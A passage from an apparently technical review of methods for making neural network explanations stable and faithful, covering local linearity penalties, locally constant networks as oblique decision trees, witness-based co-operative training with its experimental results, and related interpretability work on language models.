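ROLL pushes borders away from the data even where the gradient would hardly change on crossing them. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the departure from linearity itself. If ℓ is the prediction loss at an input x, their measure is

largest value of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)| over all allowed changes δ

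This is the largest error the linear approximation makes anywhere in the neighbourhood, so one sharp bend increases it much more than many small bends do.

Qin and colleagues wanted to make networks resist attacks on their predictions. Adversarial training attacks each example by taking repeated gradient steps, which is slow. With too few steps, the network can learn a loss surface so jagged that the weak attack fails while stronger ones still succeed. If the loss is nearly linear, a couple of steps are enough to find a strong attack. But a linear loss can still rise steeply, so they also penalised the size of the change the gradient predicts.

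On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, their network classified 47% of images correctly under attack, against 39.7% for adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255, the method did no better than competing methods. Its accuracy under attack was 6.1%, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 51.2%.

These results show that training for local linearity can have a substantial effect on large networks, for input changes much larger than ROLL's certified margins. They don't show that explanations became stable, because Qin and colleagues measured the loss, which is almost flat wherever the network is confident and correct, even if the individual class scores are nonlinear there. They also used gradient search to find the worst δ, so their measure doesn't guarantee local linearity.

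### Whether a stable gradient is a good explanation

A constant function's gradients are perfectly stable because they are all zero, but it is useless as a predictor. Strong ROLL penalties move a network somewhat toward a constant function. On MNIST, accuracy fell as Lee and colleagues raised the penalty to enlarge the margins. In their two-dimensional toy problem, the ROLL network developed a central region where the gradient is zero. A gradient explanation there assigns no importance to either input, although the network still makes a prediction.

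The 97% MNIST network put some visually similar digits with different labels, such as a 1 and a 7, in the same linear region. It can still classify both correctly, because one linear function can give them different labels. But the gradient of the score for "7" is identical for both images, so the saliency map for that class is too. In the 98% network, all the digits that shared a region had the same label.

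Stability seems necessary for relying on a local explanation, even if it is not sufficient. Someone who reads a saliency map as an account of how the network treats similar images assumes that the gradient is about the same for those images. But the gradient needs to be only roughly constant over the range of images the reader has in mind, whereas the margin ROLL certifies guarantees an exactly constant gradient over a range too small to see.

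More recent certificates test explanations against the model's predictions. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) consider explanations that select the most important features, such as patches of an image, and hide the rest. They ask whether the model makes the same prediction when it sees a few more features. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a loggerhead turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but switched to "coral reef" when it saw three more.

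Proving that no small addition changes the prediction generally requires checking every combination. Jin and colleagues instead estimate how often the prediction stays the same under random additions. About 150 samples are enough to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence, whatever the model or the number of features. The method therefore works on networks that have no linear regions, but even when the rate is high, rare additions may still change the prediction.

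A constant classifier would also pass this test perfectly, so a stability score means little unless accuracy is reported with it. Earlier certificates of this kind averaged a model's predictions over copies of the input with features randomly hidden, which makes the model less sensitive to any one feature. Hiding every feature would make the classifier constant. Jin and colleagues found that mild averaging improved stability with little loss of accuracy.

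### Turning gradients into decision trees

In their next paper, *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019), Lee and Jaakkola made use of the jumps between regions. Any model that takes only a piecewise linear network's gradients as input gives a constant output in each region, and they call this a locally constant network. They compute the gradients of all the hidden neurons with respect to the input, then feed them to a linear model or a small neural network that makes the prediction.

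They prove that these networks represent exactly the same class of functions as oblique decision trees. An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, for example whether x₁ ≥ 3. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of inputs at each branch. A small network with one neuron per layer shows the connection:

z₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1

z₂ = −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 + 4·ReLU(z₁)

The first test in the tree is whether z₁ ≥ 0. If it fails, the ReLU gives zero and the next test is −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 ≥ 0. If it succeeds, the extra term changes the next test to −3x₂ + 8 ≥ 0. Two neurons therefore produce three tests and four leaves, each with its own constant output. In general, M neurons give a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. Conversely, one can turn any oblique tree into a network by giving each test its own neuron in a single hidden layer and using a table to map the neurons' on and off states to the leaf values.

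The saving in neurons means that a network with M neurons can represent only some of the trees of depth M. Ten neurons produce 1,023 tests from ten sets of weights, so the tests cannot all be independent. In the example, the weights of the two possible second tests differ by (4, −4), a multiple of the first test's weights. Lee and Jaakkola argue that sharing weights between tests helps to prevent overfitting.

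Training is awkward because a neuron that is off provides no useful signal for learning its gradient. Lee and Jaakkola start with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and gradually shift to ReLU. They also randomly drop weights during training.

On five datasets of molecular properties, the locally constant network beat all rival methods for training a single tree. On the largest, which concerns activity against HIV, it scored 0.728 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best rival scored 0.636. On the one regression task, its error was only slightly lower than the best rival's, at 1.508 against 1.530. A random forest, which averages many ordinary trees, did better than the single network on all five datasets. An ensemble based on a smoothed version of the network beat gradient-boosted trees on every dataset and random forests on two.

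The tree describes the network exactly, even at the borders, which no gradient explanation can do. But it may not be readable, because Lee and Jaakkola allowed depths of up to 12, which means as many as 4,095 tests, and on the classification tasks each test could involve 2,048 chemical features. The conversion also doesn't make the network more stable. At a border, the prediction of a locally constant network can jump, while in an ordinary ReLU network only the gradient does.

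### Local linearity in language models

Like other networks with smooth activations, large language models generally have no linear regions. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, nevertheless obtained an almost exact linear description of several models, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. The method resembles Lee and colleagues' use of a frozen copy to compute gradients. Golden fixes the non-linear parts of the computation, such as the attention weights, at the values they take on a given prompt. This leaves one matrix for each input token, and together the matrices reproduce the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at standard precision.

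A few directions account for most of the matrices' effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", some of the strongest directions corresponded to likely next words, such as "most", and others to bridges and local geography.

The description holds only at that prompt. The frozen values in a transformer change whenever the input changes, whereas the on and off states of a ReLU network stay fixed throughout a linear region. One example is the activation function x·sigmoid(x), which some of these models use. At x = 1 the sigmoid is 0.731, so the frozen version is 0.731x. This gives the correct output at x = 1, but the function's slope there is 0.928. At x = 1.1 the function equals 0.825, while the frozen version gives 0.804 and the tangent gives 0.824. The frozen coefficients therefore split one output into contributions from its inputs, but they do not measure how the output would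 respond to a change in the prompt.

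## Training a complex model to agree with simple local witnesses

Lee and colleagues' other method compares a network with a simple model over a set of similar inputs, rather than using the gradient at a single input. Unlike ROLL, it does not require a piecewise linear network. It also works for inputs such as molecules, which cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts.

### Predictor, witness and deviation

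The predictor f is the complex model, and a witness g is a member of the chosen simple family, such as a linear function or a shallow decision tree. Each data point x has a neighbourhood B(x), which is a finite set of inputs around it. In a time series, this can be the time steps just before and after x. For a molecule, it can be other molecules with similar chemical substructures. The deviation d(f(x′), g(x′)) is zero when the two outputs are equal and positive otherwise. The disagreement around x is then

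D(x) = minimum over witnesses g of the average of d(f(x′), g(x′)) over all x′ in B(x)

Each neighbourhood gets its own best witness.

Lee and colleagues describe training as a co-operative game. One player picks the witnesses to minimise their disagreement with the predictor, and the other adjusts the predictor to minimise a mixture of prediction loss and disagreement. Both players gain from agreement, unlike in a generative adversarial network, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Training alternates between fitting the witnesses to the predictor's current outputs and updating the predictor with the witnesses held fixed. Decision trees can serve as witnesses because no derivative has to pass through the fitting step. Other co-operative games in this literature select a few words of a text as the rationale for a prediction, whereas a witness describes how the output varies across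 a neighbourhood.

### Three ways to limit disagreement

The strictest criterion is a uniform limit on the disagreement:

minimise Σ loss(f(x), y), subject to D(x) ≤ δ for every training point x

A single neighbourhood where the data do not suit the witness family can then force the predictor to fit badly. The symmetric game replaces the limit with a penalty, so that a large disagreement in one place is costly but allowed:

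minimise Σ [loss(f(x), y) + λ · D(x)]

Here each training point usually belongs to several neighbourhoods, so several witnesses influence its prediction, perhaps in conflicting directions. Neighbourhoods of different sizes also make the computation harder to run in parallel. The asymmetric game avoids both problems:

minimise Σ [loss(f(x), y) + λ · d(f(x), ĝ(x))]

In the asymmetric game, the witness ĝ still has to fit the whole neighbourhood of x, but the predictor is penalised only for disagreeing with it at x itself. On one time-series task, the asymmetric game processed 20.6 sequences per second and the symmetric game 14.6. An algebraic shortcut raised the symmetric game's speed to 20.4, but it works only when the deviation is a squared error.

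### A three-point example and the general equilibrium

Suppose three points share one neighbourhood and have labels 0, 0 and 3. The witness is a constant, the loss and deviation are squared errors, and λ = 1. If the predictor starts by matching the labels exactly, the best witness is their average, 1. With the witness held at 1, the best prediction for each point is halfway between its label and 1, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 2. These predictions still average 1, so refitting the witness changes nothing. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

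The distances from the witness have halved, from 1, 1 and 2 to 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The mean squared deviation has therefore dropped from 2 to 0.5, but the mean squared prediction error has risen from 0 to 0.5. With λ = 3, the predictions would be 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5. Both games have the same solution here because all three points have the same neighbourhood.

The uniform limit has no effect until the deviation reaches δ, whereas the games move predictions towards the witness wherever the two differ. With δ = 0.5, the limit again gives 0.5, 0.5 and 2, but with δ = 2 or more the predictor keeps the labels.

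Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear witnesses and squared errors. At every equilibrium of the asymmetric game,

f(x) = [y + λ · ĝ(x)] / (1 + λ)

The symmetric game replaces ĝ(x) with the average prediction of all the witnesses whose neighbourhoods include x. When the witnesses are constant, both games therefore smooth the labels. The asymmetric game averages over one neighbourhood at a time, while the symmetric game averages those averages, so its smoothing spreads twice as fast.

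The proof assumes an unconstrained predictor, which can take any value at each training point regardless of its values elsewhere. A real network shares its weights across all inputs, so changing one prediction changes others. The theorem describes the intended solution only at the training points, and it doesn't show that alternating updates of a network will reach that solution.

### How large a neighbourhood must be

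If a neighbourhood is too small, the witness fits the predictor perfectly there and the penalty has no effect. If the three points above have inputs 0, 1 and 2, and the witness is a straight line instead of a constant, the predictions become −0.25, 0.5 and 2.75. Without the middle point, a line passes through both remaining labels, so the predictor can match them without penalty however large λ is.

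Lee and colleagues call a neighbourhood size m effective if, for any predictor outside the witness family, no witness exactly matches the predictor on some set of m inputs. The smallest effective size for linear witnesses with d coefficients is d + 1, because such a function can generally match d points. In the line example, d is 2 (a slope and an intercept), so three points are enough. A decision tree of depth k can put up to 2ᵏ points in separate leaves, so its smallest effective size is 2ᵏ + 1.

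This guarantee is weak because it establishes only that a revealing set of m inputs exists, and the neighbourhoods in a given dataset may not be such sets. Smaller neighbourhoods can also have some effect, for example when the tree-building algorithm does not find the best tree.

### Predicting toxicity

The largest test of the tree witnesses on labelled data used Tox21, a dataset of 7,831 molecules with 12 yes-or-no toxicity labels. The predictor was a graph convolutional network, which works directly on a molecule's atoms and bonds. The witnesses were decision trees that test whether a molecule contains particular substructures. Each neighbourhood consisted of molecules with a similarity score above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

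Lee and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random toxic molecule above a random non-toxic one. They measured agreement similarly, as the share of pairs ranked by the predictor that the witnesses ranked the same way.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Symmetric game | Uniform limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's AUC | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.744 |
| Witnesses' AUC | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
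| Agreement across the test data | 0.922 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| Agreement within neighbourhoods | 0.735 | 0.759 | 0.764 |

The symmetric game improved agreement without reducing accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly, from 0.815 to 0.826, but this may be due to chance, because the test set had only about 780 molecules and the rarest label was positive for 3.5% of them. The uniform limit gave slightly better agreement within neighbourhoods than the symmetric game, but far lower accuracy. Even that network was much more accurate than a single ordinary decision tree, which reached 0.617.

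Agreement across the test data is the more impressive result, but it compares each witness with the predictor only at the molecule at the centre of its neighbourhood. Agreement within neighbourhoods is closer to the definition of functional transparency, but the gain there is just 0.024. The scores within neighbourhoods are low partly because a tree gives every molecule in the same leaf the same value, and the measure counts such ties as disagreement.

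About 40% of the molecules also had neighbourhoods of at most two, counting the molecule itself. A tree with a single split can match two molecules exactly, so the game does not effectively constrain the predictor in these neighbourhoods. These molecules probably inflate the agreement across the test data for all the networks, including the ordinary one. The comparison between networks is still informative, but 0.967 overstates how closely simple trees describe the predictor in larger neighbourhoods.

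Making the trees three levels shallower did not reduce agreement much for the network trained with the game. Its agreement across the test data was still 0.958, higher than the ordinary network reached with the deeper trees.

### Time series and molecule codes

The trade-off is clearest in experiments on a NASA dataset of vibrations in mechanical bearings. The predictor, a recurrent network, used 80 time steps of four acceleration signals to forecast the next 20. The witnesses were linear functions of the previous two time steps, fitted on a window of up to nine steps on either side. Each witness has nine coefficients per signal, so a full window of 19 points is well above the effective size of 10.

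Results for the asymmetric game, in hundredths, were as follows:

| Penalty weight λ | Forecast error | Deviation from witness | Change in witness coefficients between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 8.136 | 4.197 | 7.341 |
| 0.1 | 8.057 | 4.178 | 7.197 |
| 1 | 8.309 | 3.431 | 5.706 |
| 10 | 9.284 | 1.127 | 1.177 |
| Linear model alone | 9.832 | 0 | 0 |

A light penalty slightly improved the forecasts, presumably by reducing overfitting. At λ = 1 the deviation fell by 18%, and the network lost about a tenth of its advantage over the linear model. At λ = 10 the deviation fell by 73%, but the network lost about two thirds of that advantage. The symmetric game gave almost the same results. Close agreement therefore made the network much less accurate on this task, because much of its advantage came from behaviour that the local linear models could not reproduce.

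A wider window makes the witnesses change more slowly from step to step, but increases both their deviation from the predictor and the forecast error. A deviation figure means little without the neighbourhood size, because choosing a smaller neighbourhood can lower the deviation.

In the 2018 workshop paper, Lee and colleagues also forecast a week of share prices from the previous month. The game reduced the deviation from 0.571 to 0.427 and raised the error only from 1.472 to 1.478. This is weaker evidence than the bearing results because the windows were far too small to be effective neighbourhoods. They contained at most 13 points, while the witnesses had 29 coefficients for each output, so only ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, kept the witnesses from fitting the predictor exactly.

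The last experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a molecule into a short numerical code and then reconstructs it. Decision trees served as witnesses for the code. Training with them reduced the deviation from 4.64 to 3.98 on 20,000 test molecules and left the autoencoder's performance about the same (−21.5 against −21.6, where higher is better). Replacing the network's code with the trees' approximation lowered the score to −25.1, so the trees still failed to capture a good deal of the code.

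In all the 2019 experiments, Lee and colleagues mainly compared their network with the same network trained without witnesses, because there was little existing work on explaining such data. This comparison shows that the penalty reduces disagreement on new data as well as on the training set, but not that witnesses work better than a simpler way of smoothing the predictor.

### A close relative, tested on people

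*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) introduced a similar method, ExpO, for tabular data. For each training example, ExpO draws random points nearby, fits a linear model to the network's outputs at those points, and penalises the remaining error. Unlike Lee and colleagues' method, ExpO differentiates through the fitting step, so it can train the network in the usual way, without alternating updates.

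They criticise Lee and colleagues' earlier method because its penalty is not differentiable, it sometimes needs expert knowledge to define neighbourhoods, and it is not well defined for general tabular data. They ran no experiment comparing the two methods, so these objections are conceptual. The first is fair for decision trees but not for linear witnesses with squared error, where the symmetric penalty has an ordinary gradient. The third is also a little strong, because Lee and colleagues allow any finite set of inputs as a neighbourhood, though they give no procedure for choosing one in a table, which ExpO in effect provides.

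On seven regression datasets, ExpO often reduced the error of local linear explanations by more than half, usually with similar or better accuracy. Plumb and colleagues found that standard penalties on the size of a network's weights did not have this effect, which is some evidence that the local comparison matters.

They then tested whether people benefited by asking participants to raise a model's predicted house price to a target, changing one feature at a time. An explanation showed the expected effect of each change. The 54 participants in the final analysis needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with an ordinary one. When asked which model's explanations were more useful, 28 chose the ExpO model's and 11 chose the ordinary model's.

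This is the kind of validation that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted for formal measures. But the task rewards accurate predictions of how the model will respond to small changes, which is exactly what ExpO optimises. The interface also hid the feature names, so the study did not test whether people learned anything about houses or could recognise a bad reason for a prediction.

### What a close match can miss

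A simple model can closely match a predictor's outputs and still miss what makes the predictor worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear model to imitate it. The imitation accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in costs, and a linear model trained directly on the costs accounted for 78%. Eshbaugh tested one imitation for the whole dataset, so the result does not carry over directly to local witnesses. On Tox21 the witnesses were almost as accurate as the predictor, though the tiny neighbourhoods must have helped.

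Time series inputs pose a further problem. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that explanations should use concepts that experts already reason with. An engineer monitoring a machine thinks about overheating and accumulated thermal stress, not about the temperature reading at a particular time step. De Felice and colleagues think a simple mechanism is enough only when its inputs already correspond to such concepts. They would train models to represent the concepts explicitly, normally with labels for each one, and they doubt that penalties on an otherwise flexible model can guarantee much about its mechanisms.

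Their paper argues for a research programme and does not test witnesses, but it identifies a real gap in the bearing experiment. A witness there gives the weight of each acceleration signal at the last two time steps, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge the "uninterpretable nature of temporal signals". They suggest that the pattern of weights is still a simple way to follow the network's behaviour. That may help someone notice when the behaviour changes, but an engineer would need more work to find out why.

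### Later ways to train for explanation

In the workshop paper, Lee and colleagues also tried a network that, like Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining model, outputs its own linear coefficients and needs a penalty to keep them accurate. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, show that without a penalty, such a network can predict correctly with the wrong coefficients. If the true function is x₁ + 3x₂, its value at (2, 4) is 14. Coefficients of 7 and 0 also give 14, but they are wrong about the effect of each input. In one experiment, the true local effects of two inputs were 0.667 and 0.905, but an unpenalised network produced coefficients of −0.005 and 0.009, and nearly all of its output came from the intercept.

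They fixed this by penalising the gap between the network's predictions at nearby points and the linear function its coefficients define. The reported effects became 0.656 and 0.913, with almost no change in prediction error. Across seven real datasets, average AUC rose from 0.808 to 0.818. But plain logistic regression averaged 0.820, so there is little evidence from these datasets that the network was needed.

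The simple model can also make the prediction itself. In *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) fit a separate linear model for each new input, with help from a complex "teacher" model. They give more weight to training examples for which the teacher's predictions are similar to its prediction for the new input, and they add that prediction to the fit as an extra data point. In predicting cars' fuel economy, the method's squared error was 5.59, compared with 5.25 for the teacher and 10.81 for one linear model fitted to all the cars. The method nearly matched its teachers across 17 datasets.

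Here the explanation exactly matches the model that makes the prediction. But a changed input gets a new linear model, so the original coefficients do not show exactly how the prediction would change. The teacher, which remains opaque, also determines which examples count as similar.

Work on language models has mostly studied the network's internals rather than its local behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. The circuits, or parts of the network, needed for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall performance. One circuit measured how deeply brackets were nested by averaging over the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would fail on longer lists. Predicting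 a failure is a stronger test of an explanation than matching the model on typical inputs.

Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists the extra computation and the difficulty of scaling as open problems.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) leave the model they want to explain unchanged and train a second one to describe it. They train it on the results of existing interpretability methods, such as descriptions of what activates an internal feature. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, an explainer trained from a copy of the same model scored 76.2 out of 100 on new features, while one trained from Qwen3-8B, a different model of similar size, scored 70.3. An explainer trained from the closely related Llama-3-8B did as well as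 the copy, so the advantage seems to come from similar internal representations. Unlike witness training, this approach works on a finished model, but it doesn't make that model simpler to describe.
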